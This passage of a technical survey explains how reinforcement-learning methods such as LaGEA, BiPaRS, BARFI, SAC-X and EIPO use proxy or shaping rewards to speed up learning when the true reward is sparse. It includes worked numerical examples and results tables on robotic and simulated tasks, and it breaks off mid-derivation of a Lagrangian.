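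The task reward is 1 for success and −1 otherwise. The agent trains on

r = r_task + m · ρ · r̃

where m is 1 if the task reward is −1, and 0 if it is 1. The weight ρ falls as an estimate of progress, P, rises from 0 to 1:

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

Because ρ is always below 1, a step without success has a total reward below zero, and a step with success gets exactly 1. The agent therefore can't earn more by hovering near the goal than by finishing the task, whatever mistakes the vision-language model makes. The guidance can still reward one kind of failure more than another, which affects what the agent tries.

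The guidance never fades out completely, because ρ_min is above zero. However, it can fade too early if the goal score is faulty, because P is the larger of the recent success rate and the square of the fraction of steps on which the goal score improved. If the score improves on 80% of steps, P is at least 0.64 even if the robot never succeeds.

| Simulated benchmark | Task reward only | FuRL | LaGEA |
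|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, fixed goals | 37.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Meta-World, random goals | 49.8% | 64.6% | 70.4% |
| Four tasks with a Fetch arm | 34.2% | 44.2% | 51.7% |

LaGEA outperforms FuRL, an earlier method that also uses a vision-language model, by 4, 5.8 and 7.5 percentage points. The abstract's figures of 5.3%, 9% and 17% are relative gains. Neither method exceeded 4% on Meta-World's pick-and-place and peg-insertion tasks. In 2017, hindsight relabelling solved tasks that closely resemble the Fetch tasks, but Chowdhury and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

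The LaGEA paper didn't measure how much bias its guidance left, but one of its baselines shows that a similar proxy can hurt performance without LaGEA's safeguards. With fixed goals, agents that received the task reward plus scores from LIV, a pretrained robotics reward model, succeeded on 28% of attempts, compared with 37% for the task reward alone. On door opening, success fell from 50% to zero. LaGEA also uses LIV to process its images, so the difference between its results and the baseline's probably has a lot to do with how it turns the processed images into a reward.

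### Learned progress scores on physical robots

Other researchers train a model to estimate how much of a task a robot has completed. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach. A common training method labels each frame of a successful demonstration by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through counts as 50% progress. These labels always rise, so the model may keep raising its score after a robot drops the object.

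In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used their progress score in a form of reward shaping designed to preserve the best policy. An optional check estimates progress both forward from the start and backward from the goal. If the estimates disagree, the program mostly keeps its previous score, because the input is probably unfamiliar to the model. After adapting the model with one demonstration, they raised a physical robot's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour. *RARM* (2026) also limits the reward when the progress estimate is uncertain, since progress models can give high scores to states that look right but are physically wrong.

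In *Event2Reward* (2026), Nie, Fan and colleagues trained a progress model on real setbacks. Annotators marked where robots stalled, lost progress or recovered. If a robot dropped a cup, the model had to score the state after the drop below the state before it, but annotators didn't have to decide exactly how much progress remained. The robot then trained on the sparse success reward plus γp′ − p, where p and p′ are the model's progress scores for the current and next states. The researchers froze the model during this training and set p to zero for terminal states.

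They tested this on physical Franka arms, with 30 minutes of training for each run:

| Tasks | Success reward only | Robometer | Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three precise insertion tasks | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Three other manipulation tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

Robometer is an earlier progress model. Each figure averages three training runs per task, with 20 test episodes per run.

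These are true success rates, so the progress score clearly helped within half an hour. Using the score as a potential also gives good reason to expect no lasting change in the best policy. But Nie and colleagues neither trained the robots until they stopped improving nor removed the score to see whether success rose further, so the results can't rule out some remaining bias.

The score was still often wrong. In a separate test, training a similar model on setbacks made it correctly lower its score after a lasting setback more often, but only in 54% of comparisons, up from 42%. Policies trained with the better model nevertheless learned considerably faster.

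Less accurate scores sometimes hurt performance in simulation. On one set of ten tasks, agents with only the success reward reached 66.4%, compared with 56.4% for Robometer, 64.0% for Robo-Dopamine and 76.3% for Event2Reward. The two older models, Robometer and Robo-Dopamine, also finished slightly below the success reward alone on a second set, but above it on two others. Most of the losses are small enough to be noise, but Robometer's ten-point loss is less likely to be. Training on the first two sets stopped after 200,000 steps, so that loss may come from slower learning rather than a permanently worse policy.

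*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) drops elapsed time. Its model learns the probability that an attempt will succeed from the policy's own successes and failures. With γ = 1, an exact estimate would equal the state's true value under the current policy, so any error in the proxy would come from estimating the true reward rather than from defining progress differently.

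## BiPaRS and learning the proxy's weight from the true reward

LaGEA lowers the weight on its guidance by a formula that its designers wrote in advance, and the wrestlers' schedule followed the clock. Another option is to let the true reward set the weight while the agent trains. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, did this with a method they call BiPaRS (pronounced "bypass"). The agent trains on

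r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) + z(s, a) · f(s, a)

where r is the true reward, f is the proxy, and z is a weight that a small neural network computes for each state and action. The weight can be negative, in which case the agent loses reward for doing what the proxy favours.

Training has two levels. The inner level changes the policy's parameters, θ, to raise the return on r̃. The outer level changes the weight network's parameters, φ, to raise the true return of the policy that the inner level produces.

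In theory, this removes the proxy's bias. The outer level can always set z to zero everywhere, which gives ordinary training on the true reward, so if both levels found their exact optimum, the proxy could never lower the final policy's true return. In practice, the result depends on how well the outer level can estimate which weights help.

### The chain rule through one update

The weights affect the true return only indirectly, by changing the rewards that change the policy. Suppose the inner level takes one policy-gradient step with learning rate α:

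θ′ = θ + α · Σᵢ ∇θ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · Q̃(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where Q̃ is the blended return that followed each sampled action. By the chain rule,

dJ_true/dφ = (dJ_true/dθ′) · (dθ′/dφ)

The first factor is the effect on the true return of a small change in the updated policy. It is an ordinary policy gradient, computed from the true reward alone. The second factor is the distance that a small change in the weights would have moved the policy. The true rewards and the old parameters θ count as constants here, so only the proxy's part of Q̃ remains:

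dθ′/dφ = α · Σᵢ ∇θ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ) · Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇φ z(sₜ, aₜ)

The inner sum runs over the steps from action i onwards. From right to left, ∇φ z gives the change in the weight, f converts it into a change in reward, and ∇θ log π converts that into a change in the policy. The outer level raises the proxy's weight if the proxy moves the policy in a direction that increases the true return, and lowers it if the proxy moves the policy the other way.

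We can illustrate this with numbers by reducing the cup task to a single choice between hovering and letting go. Hovering earns a proxy reward of 1 and no true reward. Letting go earns no proxy reward and an average true reward of 0.2, because it works one time in five. The policy has one parameter θ and lets go with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). We start with θ = 0, so p = 0.5, and use a single weight z = 1 and α = 1.

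- The inner gradient is p(1 − p)(0.2 − z) = 0.25 × (−0.8) = −0.2. The new parameter is θ′ = −0.2, and the chance of letting go drops to 45%.
- At the new policy, dJ_true/dθ′ = 0.45 × 0.55 × 0.2, or about 0.05, so letting go more often would raise the true return.
- A higher weight would have moved θ′ down, since dθ′/dz = −0.25.
- The outer gradient is 0.05 × (−0.25), or about −0.012. With an outer learning rate of 10, z falls from 1 to 0.88.

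Repeating the two steps gives:

| Updates | Weight z | Chance of letting go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 32% |
| 12 | −0.24 | 35% |
| 17 | −0.83 | 55% |

The outer gradient points in the right direction from the first update, but the policy gets worse until z drops below 0.2. The policy takes 17 updates to perform better than it did at the start.

### Three ways to estimate the outer gradient

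Hu and colleagues tested three estimates of this gradient, each of which leaves something out:

- *Explicit mapping* feeds the weight to the policy as an extra input and measures how the policy's choices change with that input. This is the cheapest method, but it ignores the main effect of the weights, which is to change what training rewards.
- *Meta-gradient learning* is the one-update chain rule above. It ignores the part that earlier weights played in producing θ.
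- *Incremental meta-gradient learning* keeps a running estimate of how φ has influenced θ through all earlier updates. This requires second derivatives of the policy, at a cost that grows with the cube of the number of parameters. For the largest simulated robot, the researchers shrank the policy network and dropped the second-derivative term.

The second and third methods also treat the sampled episodes as fixed, although a different policy would have visited different states. None of the three accounts for effects beyond the current update.

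### Harmful proxies on a cart-pole

The main tests used a cart that has to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. In one version of the task the agent chose the exact force, and in the other it could only push left or right. The true reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. A helpful proxy added 0.1 whenever the agent pushed the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. A harmful proxy subtracted 0.1 whenever the pole's angle got smaller, which penalized the agent for straightening the pole. A third proxy was random, with values between −1 and 1. All weights started at 1, and Hu and colleagues averaged each result over 20 runs.

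| Proxy and version | Steps upright, PPO without a proxy | Steps upright, BiPaRS |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful, left or right | 170 | almost 200 |
| Harmful, exact force | about 180 | 130 with explicit mapping, about 180 with the other two |
| Harmful, left or right | 170 | above 170 with the two meta-gradient methods |
| Random, exact force | about 180 | about 170 at best |
| Random, left or right | 170 | 150 |

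With the harmful proxy, both a fixed sum and the 2015 method that turns advice into a potential did badly throughout training. The BiPaRS weights became negative, so the agents were rewarded for the corrections that the proxy penalized. New policies trained by reusing these weights learned faster and ended up better than those trained without a proxy.

This is a good result, but the harmful proxy was easy to repair. It was nearly the opposite of a good proxy, so it contained almost as much information, and changing the sign of the weight recovered it. The random proxy is closer to a signal with no useful content, so the best weights would be close to zero. BiPaRS did better than the fixed sum with this proxy, but it finished below plain PPO in both versions, and some of the proxy's bias remained in the policy.

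The researchers also chose the weight network's learning rate to suit the proxy. They set it to 0.00001 for the helpful proxy and to 0.0005, fifty times higher, for the harmful and random ones, so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who doesn't know whether the proxy is harmful can't choose the rate this way. Bahrpeyma lists the relationship between a reward's speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as an unresolved problem for adaptive rewards in general.

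A separate weight for every state and action wasn't always useful either. When the proxy was uniformly helpful or uniformly harmful, the method with a single learned weight learned faster and better than all the others. The weight network was useful only when the proxy was helpful for a pole leaning right and harmful for one leaning left, because no single weight suits both cases.

For a harder test, the researchers trained five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator with a proxy that rewarded gentle use of the motors, which conflicts with moving well. On the one-legged Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods did far better than the fixed sum. The robots first reduced their effort and then increased it, as we'd expect if the weight starts at 1 and then falls. But the true reward in these tasks arrives at every step, so the outer level had plenty of information.

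### Learning the whole proxy

The use of the chain rule through one update comes from *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018). That paper built on a 2010 proposal that the best reward for training a limited agent may differ from the reward its designers use to judge it. The first researchers to try this searched exhaustively through possible rewards. A gradient method, also from 2010, worked only for agents that plan with a fixed search procedure, and Zheng and colleagues extended it to agents that learn.

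In this method, the designer supplies no proxy. A network produces an extra reward between −1 and 1 for each action, and the outer level trains this network to raise the true return. The outer level reuses the episode from the inner update and corrects for the change in policy by weighting each action by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. BiPaRS instead collects new episodes with the updated policy. Reuse saves data, but a lucky success then influences both the policy and the reward that is supposed to improve it.

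Agents with the learned reward beat agents trained on the game score alone on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% on nine of them. The comparison somewhat favors the learned reward, because the researchers reported the best of several settings for each game but left the baseline at its defaults. They also tested five MuJoCo robots whose true reward was accumulated and delivered every 20 steps. Without tuning for individual robots, they found that the learned reward improved performance on four of the five and reduced it on the four-legged Ant.

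In the MuJoCo tests, the inner level used the learned reward plus 0.01 times the true reward. When the researchers removed the true reward from this sum, performance stayed about the same on three robots, fell on one and rose on another. So the true reward can control the policy almost entirely through the outer level.

### Looking further than one update

A gradient through one update favours weights that raise the true return immediately. The earlier wrestler could win only by leaning and stepping at the same moment, and had settled on standing still. A proxy that rewards both actions would eventually take the wrestler past the point where attacking earns more true reward than standing still. But at first the wrestler loses more bouts, so the outer level lowers the proxy's weight and the wrestler keeps standing still.

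Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, criticise earlier methods for this reason, since one or a few inner steps can't fully describe where the inner level will end up. Their method, BARFI, differentiates the end point instead. At a finished policy θ*, the inner update is zero. If the reward changes slightly, the policy has to move until the update is zero again, and the distance it moves is

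dθ*/dφ = −H⁻¹A

where A is the update that the change in reward would cause, and H is the rate at which the update changes as the policy's parameters move. BARFI doesn't need a record of the path that training took, and it approximates the inverse of H with a series.

BARFI also learns the discount factor, and its outer level slightly penalises high values. Without this penalty, ignoring a good proxy would score as well as using it if both led to the same final policy. A reward that works with a low discount factor must give useful feedback quickly, so the penalty favours proxies that speed up learning.

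Gupta and colleagues tested BARFI with good and bad proxies. The maximum score is about 500 in cart-pole and about 1 in mountain-car.

| Task and what the proxy rewards | BARFI | Fixed sum | Shaping with an action-based potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, copying a good policy | 487 | 499 | 9 |
| Cart-pole, copying a bad policy | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| Mountain car, copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
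| Mountain car, high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI was the only method that worked in all four cases, although it lost a little performance when the proxy was good. The potentials in the last column depended on the agent's actions, which the researchers acknowledge breaks the 1999 theorem's guarantee, so those results aren't evidence against the theorem. One grid gave a bonus of 50 for entering the centre and 100 for reaching the goal, which rewards circling, as in the bicycle example. There, BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre.

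Differentiating the end point creates a new difficulty, because a small change in z may not change the best policy. In the one-choice cup task, the best policy is to hover every time, whether z is 1 or 0.9. The true return is zero in both cases, so the outer gradient is zero and z doesn't move. Gupta and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend regularising the policy, for example by rewarding *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the optimal policy lets go with probability 1 / (1 + e^((z − 0.2)/τ)). At τ = 0.2, this probability rises from 1.8% to 2.9% when z falls from 1 to 0.9, so the outer gradient is no longer zero. At τ = 0.05, the probability is about one in nine million at z = 1, and the gradient is almost zero again.

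BARFI's gradient also assumes that the inner level has finished training, but in practice it stops after a set number of updates. The researchers respond that the error stays bounded if the policy is close to the end point, and that each inner run starts from the last one's result. This is reasonable for small changes in reward, but less reassuring early in training, when the policy may be far from an end point.

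### Removing the second derivatives

BARFI's H contains second derivatives, which are hard to estimate from sampled episodes. *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity* (Yang, Gao and Yuan, 2025) avoids them by directly differentiating the formula for the best policy with an entropy bonus. But this solves the problem with the bonus included, and an agent that has to stay partly random may do worse on the real task.

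*A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the bonus during training so that the problem approaches the original one. It also replaces the requirement that the policy be optimal for its training reward with a penalty for falling short, so the method needs only first derivatives. The policy and the reward update together, so the method doesn't have to finish an inner run before each change to the reward.

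The proof shows only that the algorithm converges to a point where the outer gradient is zero, which need not be the best weighting. For an error of ε, the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε³ if the bonus stays and as 1/ε¹⁰ if it is removed. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 8 with the bonus and by about 1,000 without it. These are upper bounds, so the algorithm may need fewer samples. It did better than comparable algorithms in a grid and in training a small language model to write happy tweets.

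### When the true reward is almost never seen

The proof by Zeng and colleagues assumes that an episode can start in any state. For the cup robot, some episodes would have to start with the cup almost on the shelf, which would remove most of the difficulty of a sparse reward. Without such starts, the outer level gets as little information from the true reward as the policy does.

The cup calculation above used exact averages, but a real program has to estimate dJ_true/dθ′ from samples. If the robot lets go half the time and a fifth of those attempts succeed, one episode in ten succeeds. A plain estimate from 100 episodes then has a standard error of about 30% of the gradient. If only a tenth of the episodes have true labels, the error is about as large as the gradient. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the error is about 14 times the gradient even with every episode labelled, and only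 one batch in 200 contains a success.

In the other 199 batches, the estimated outer gradient is zero and z stays at 1. Meanwhile, the inner level keeps training the robot to hover, which makes successes even rarer. Starting z near zero would avoid this, but then the proxy would give no help when the robot most needs it.

A partial answer to this objection is that a single weight is much simpler to learn than a policy with thousands of parameters, so a handful of successes might be enough to set it. The good results for a single weight on the cart-pole fit this idea but don't settle the matter, because the cart-pole's true reward, like that of the balancing bicycle, arrives often from the start. Zheng and colleagues delayed the true reward by at most 40 steps, and wrote that more work was needed to make the method robust or to understand when it helps.

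### Searching with a validation score

Designers who have only a final score for each policy can learn the reward weights without the outer gradient. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents GERS, which uses an evolutionary search as the outer level. In each round, the search proposes 60 sets of reward weights, trains a policy briefly with each, and scores the policies on the true reward in separate validation environments. The scores guide the next 60 proposals, and the best policy becomes the starting point for the next round.

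The aim was to train robots in one simulated environment so that they would also work under different physical conditions, such as changed friction or mass. The extra reward was a weighted sum of the robot's state and action measurements. The table gives average true returns in 100 new environments over five trials.

| Robot | PPO | GERS | PPO trained on the validation environments too |
|---|---|---|---|
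| Inverted pendulum | 527 | 927 | 907 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,674 | 1,260 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,563 | 3,992 | 4,956 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,566 | 2,741 |

GERS did about as well as training directly on the validation environments, although it used only scores from them. The researchers caution that some of the gain may come from picking the best of many policies rather than from the extra reward. They recommend a control run that selects policies the same way but leaves the reward unchanged. They tested only tasks with dense true rewards.

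The search also takes a lot of computation. A full run of 100 rounds uses about 490 million training steps and 600,000 validation episodes, compared with 30 million training steps for plain PPO. Each candidate trains for only 81,920 steps before its score determines whether it is kept, so the search can favor short-term gains. It too could reject the wrestler's useful proxy if the wrestler's results got worse before they improved.

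### Overfitting a few true labels

Most designers with a sparse true reward can't collect 600,000 scores, and choosing weights from only a few scores risks overfitting. Suppose 60 sets of weights all produce policies that succeed half the time, and the designers score each policy on 20 labelled episodes. The best-scoring policy will appear to succeed about 75% of the time by luck alone. With 100 labelled episodes per policy, it will still appear to succeed about 62% of the time.

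To guard against this, Usaratniwart and colleagues drew new starting positions in every round, carried forward the best policy of the current round rather than the best score ever seen, and kept the final test environments separate. Even so, noise in the rankings kept the search from fully converging. Designers can use a separate test set to see how much of an improvement was luck, but this uses up true labels that could have trained the policy.

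Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried a much smaller search on language models in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. A reward model scored each complete answer, and two standard methods for explaining a model's output, SHAP and LIME, estimated how much each token had contributed to the score. The researchers then used a statistical search to choose how to weight these token scores. They ran 25 trials with 80 training samples each and compared the trials by average score on validation prompts.

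The results were mixed. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. On one dataset, the search raised the win rate from 54.0% to 55.8% with SHAP and from 54.4% to 57.6% with LIME. On another, it raised the win rate from 53.8% to 60.8% with SHAP but lowered it from 59.2% to 56.7% with LIME. The validation scores came from a reward model, so the search could improve those scores but could not correct the reward model's mistakes.

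## SAC-X and proxies used only to gather experience

A learned weight, as in BiPaRS, still puts the proxy into the reward that the policy maximises. Designers can instead use the proxy only to guide how the agent collects experience, and train a separate policy on the true reward alone. Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues (2018) did this with a robot arm in *Learning by Playing*, using a method called Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X). SAC-X depends on *off-policy* learning, in which an agent learns the value of one policy from actions that another policy chose.

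SAC-X trains one policy for each reward. In its block-stacking task, the true reward was 1 while a small block rested on a larger one without touching the table or the arm, and 0 otherwise. The task also had 13 auxiliary rewards, for touching something, touching nothing, moving either block, and getting the blocks into various positions relative to each other. Some of these hardly track stacking, but a proxy used only for exploration doesn't have to rank behaviour correctly, as long as pursuing it takes the agent to useful states.

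### One episode, step by step

An episode in simulation lasted 360 steps, or 18 seconds.

1. A scheduler picks a policy, for example the one that learns to move the small block. In one version, SAC-U, the choice is random. In the other, SAC-Q, the scheduler favours policies that led to a high stacking return in recent episodes.
2. The chosen policy controls the arm for 180 steps.
3. At every step, the program computes all 14 rewards and stores them with the state, the action and the probability of that action. If the arm pushes the small block close to the large one, the step earns rewards for touching, moving and closeness, but 0 for stacking.
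4. At step 180 the scheduler picks again, for example the stacking policy. This policy starts wherever the previous one left the arm, which is probably near a block.
5. When the episode ends, all 360 steps go into a shared replay buffer, and SAC-Q updates its estimate of the stacking return that follows each choice.
6. The program draws episodes from the buffer and updates all 14 policies, each with its own reward. The stacking policy learns even from steps on which another policy controlled the arm, but only from their stacking rewards.

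### The results in 2018

SAC-U learned to stack after about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms, or about 900 hours of simulated time in total. SAC-Q learned faster and reached slightly better final performance. A standard off-policy algorithm with only the stacking reward never learned the task.

Riedmiller and colleagues also trained an agent on all the rewards but let only its stacking policy control the arm. This agent learned later and much less reliably than SAC-X, so SAC-X's advantage came largely from letting the auxiliary policies act. In a harder task, the arm had to open a box and put two blocks inside, and only SAC-Q learned to put both in.

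A physical robot arm learned to lift a block in about 1,200 episodes, or 10 hours, and then succeeded in all of about 50 test trials. The lifting reward rose gradually with the block's height up to 7.5 cm, which weakens this result as evidence about sparse rewards. One of the auxiliary rewards was also a distance reward, and the researchers simplified the controls from nine dimensions to four.

### How bias can still reach the policy

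The stacking policy learns its values from

Q(s, a) ← r_true + γQ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the stacking policy's own next action. The auxiliary rewards don't appear, so λ is zero from the first update to the last. If an agent stores a separate value for every state and action, and its data keep covering all of them, Q-learning finds the correct values whichever policy collects the data. But SAC-X uses neural networks and limited data, so the proxy can still affect the result.

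Suppose the cup robot's exploration policy hovers near the shelf and never jerks the cup sideways. The stored data then contain no examples of jerking, so the network must extrapolate its value. If the estimate is 0.6 when the true value is 0, the estimated value of hovering one step earlier becomes 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, and the error spreads back through earlier states. The true-reward policy therefore learns to jerk the cup. If this policy controlled the robot, the robot would drop the cup and the new data would correct the estimate, but the exploration policy never collects such data.

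In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained two agents on identical data in the same order, but only one chose the actions. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for the active one. In another test, the passive agent started as an exact copy of a trained agent and learned from data the original kept producing. Its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games.

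In the Atari experiments, the gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. In SAC-X, the true-reward policy also controls the arm some of the time. SAC-U chooses among 14 policies at random, so this policy controls only about 7% of the steps. SAC-U still learned to stack, so the Atari percentages don't apply directly to SAC-X.

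*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) gives more direct evidence that scheduling can cause overestimation. It reports highly overestimated values in an agent that switches between policies in this way, and finds that they lead the policy to maximise the wrong objective. Its remedy is to penalise values outside the range of possible returns. The cup robot can't earn a true return above 1, so such a penalty would correct an estimate of 3 but not the mistaken 0.6.

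Corrections for off-policy data introduce their own errors. The usual correction is an *importance weight*, the ratio of action probabilities that Zheng and colleagues also used to reuse episodes. If the exploration policy lets go of the cup with probability 0.001 and the true-reward policy with probability 0.5, the weight is 500, and one such step can dominate an update. SAC-X uses Retrace, which caps each weight at 1. But if the ratio is 0.5 on ten steps in a row, the product of the weights is about 0.001. A success at the end then has almost no direct effect on the estimated value of the first step, and the agent must rely on its existing value estimates.

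The policies in SAC-X also share the lower layers of their networks. SAC-X averages the updates to these layers over all the rewards, and 13 of the 14 rewards in the stacking task are auxiliary. Learning to touch a block may produce features useful for stacking, and Riedmiller and colleagues suggest this is why their agent sometimes learned even when only the stacking policy acted. If the layers are too small to serve every reward, though, the auxiliary rewards can crowd out features that only stacking needs. The researchers didn't report a comparison with fully separate networks, so it is hard to know how much this happened.

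### Separate policies for exploring and for the task

*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2021) later tested the same idea with two policies, one for exploration and one for the task. The exploration policy maximised the true reward plus a novelty bonus and collected all the data. The task policy learned from this data using only the true reward. EIPO, which makes the true reward a constraint, also has two policies.

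The table compares this with a single policy trained on the sum, using the same kind of bonus. In DeepSea, the agent has to move right on every row of a grid, and in Hallway it has to walk to a goal and stay there. Each figure is the true return averaged over all of training and across five runs.

| Task | One policy, both rewards | Separate task policy, actor-critic | Separate task policy, Q-learning |
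|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 rows | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSea, 24 rows | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| Hallway, goal 10 cells away | 0.85 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| Hallway, goal 20 cells away | 0.61 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Hallway, goal 30 cells away | −0.33 | 0.55 | −0.17 |

Separation doesn't always improve performance. The actor-critic version did much better in the longest hallway and worse in several other tasks, while the Q-learning version failed in every hallway. The more consistent benefit was that performance in a small DeepSea grid depended less on the size of the bonus.

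Schäfer and colleagues think the failures came from the two policies diverging. In one task, sharp drops in return seemed to coincide with unstable importance weights, and capping the weights didn't help. Penalising differences between the policies made returns steadier. Pulling the task policy towards the exploration policy reintroduces bias from the proxy, but pulling the exploration policy towards the task policy doesn't change the task policy's objective.

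Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, kept the collected data closer to the task. Their exploration policy maximised only novelty, but the agent chose each action with a probability proportional to

π_task(a | s) × π_explore(a | s)

Suppose the task policy releases the cup 80% of the time and hovers 20%, while the exploration policy releases it 10% of the time and hovers 90%. The products are 0.08 for releasing and 0.18 for hovering. Dividing each by their sum, the robot releases the cup about 31% of the time. An action that the task policy almost never takes stays rare, however novel it is.

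On each of eight simulated control tasks, this method did about as well as the same algorithm without a bonus, or better, and it learned much faster when rewards were sparse. Adding the bonus to the reward instead hurt performance on four of the eight. Whitney and colleagues also built a task where their method was slower. The goal was tiny and close to the start, so random movements found it quickly, while the exploration policy kept leaving for new places. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) likewise mixes its two policies when collecting data, because policies with different objectives can end up arbitrarily far apart.

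Another option is to train the task policy only after exploration has finished. Mark, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Retraining for Online RL*, first trained a policy on the true reward plus a novelty bonus, then trained a new one from scratch on the collected data with the true reward alone. These are success rates on two simulated robots with sparse rewards:

| Robot | True reward only | True reward plus bonus | Retrained on true reward |
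|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0% | 18% | 48% |
| Half-cheetah | 0% | 37% | 98% |

The last two columns come close to measuring proxy bias, since the retrained policy needed no new experience. Some of the gain may come from Mark and colleagues also making the rare successes appear more often in the retraining data. However, in a separate test on other tasks, retraining from scratch with the bonus still included worked much less well, so removing the bonus mattered. The bonus also didn't fade on its own, and in one maze it grew during training.

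The retraining algorithm was *pessimistic*: it avoided giving high values to actions the data didn't cover. When the researchers gave the same data to an ordinary off-policy algorithm on two tasks, its values exploded and it learned nothing useful. Schäfer and colleagues had used ordinary algorithms, which may explain some of their failures. But pessimism also keeps the policy close to the data, so it can't find better actions that the data don't include.

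### Recent robots and language models

Robotics researchers still separate collecting data from scoring it. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), a fleet of robots trains one shared policy on old and new experience, with a reward of 1 only when an episode succeeds. This experience can also lack important states, even though it doesn't come from policies trained on a proxy. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the separation further by replacing the exploration policy with a tree search guided by uncertainty, so no policy is trained on the exploration signal.

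Language models that almost never sample a correct answer also need help with exploration (*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, 2025). But GRPO and PPO are *on-policy*, meaning they learn from answers the current model has just written. Even one update theoretically makes those answers off-policy (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering*, 2025), and answers from a separate exploration model can be much further off-policy.

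The exact correction for a whole answer multiplies the probability ratios of all its tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, a ratio of 0.99 per token gives the answer a weight of about 0.00004, while a ratio of 1.01 gives it a weight of about 21,000. Averaging the ratio over the tokens keeps the weights near 1 but makes the correction inexact. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) notes that weighting each token separately can make updates noisy, and that a few very off-policy tokens can then cause training on long answers to collapse.

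Some recent methods allow a limited amount of this error. *Beyond On-Policy Exploration* (2026) trains diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it word by word. A fixed external model supplies some of the answers, the task's verifier scores all of them, and only the target model learns. The method processes the rewards for each model's answers separately before combining them. In *EEPO* (2025), the sampling model temporarily unlearns answers it has already produced, which makes its next answers more varied.

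Neither method trains its explorer on a proxy reward, so neither is an exact counterpart of SAC-X. But both show that a verifier can remain the source of reward while something else changes which answers it scores.

### When true scores are expensive

SAC-X assumes that a program can compute every auxiliary reward for any state and action. *What, not how* (2020), a follow-up on an insertion task, states this assumption explicitly. The true reward has to be just as available, because the task policy can't learn from a stored episode without a true score or an estimate of one. If a person needed a minute to judge each episode, labeling the 1,200 lifting attempts would take 20 hours, twice as long as the robot took to make them, and labeling the 180,000 simulated stacking episodes would take 3,000 hours.

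A replay buffer lets the program use each true score in many updates, because the score describes what happened in an episode and stays valid when the policy changes. On-policy training generally needs new attempts and new true scores after each round. *HarnessX* (2026) trains language-model agents with GRPO from a buffer and discards old attempts to limit the error they introduce. With room for 1,000 attempts and 100 new ones per round, the buffer holds no attempt more than 10 rounds old.

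If a tenth of episodes have labels and one exploratory episode in 100 succeeds, a task policy trained only on the labelled episodes has about one success to learn from per 1,000 episodes collected. Scoring the unlabelled episodes with a reward model would put a proxy back into the task policy's objective.

A safer use of the proxy is to choose which episodes to label. Suppose the designers label half of the episodes that the proxy scores highly and 5% of the rest. Weighting the first group's labelled episodes by 2 and the second group's by 20 keeps the average true return correct, even if the proxy is often wrong. But a success that the proxy missed counts 20 times if it is labelled and not at all otherwise, which makes the updates noisier.

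## EIPO and HEPO, which make the true reward a constraint

SAC-X keeps the proxy out of the task policy's reward altogether. Designers can also let it in on a condition, that the policy earns at least as much true reward as some reference policy:

maximise J_true(π) + J_proxy(π), subject to J_true(π) ≥ J_true(π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference. Chen and colleagues called their version Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). Its reference is a policy trained on the true reward alone. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, instead used a policy trained on the proxy alone, and called the method Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO).

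### How a constraint becomes a changing weight

Both methods replace the constraint with a price for breaking it. They multiply the policy's lead over its reference by a number α, which can't be negative, and add the result to the objective. This gives the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, α) = J_true(π) + J_proxy(π) + α · [J_true(π) − J_true(π_ref)]

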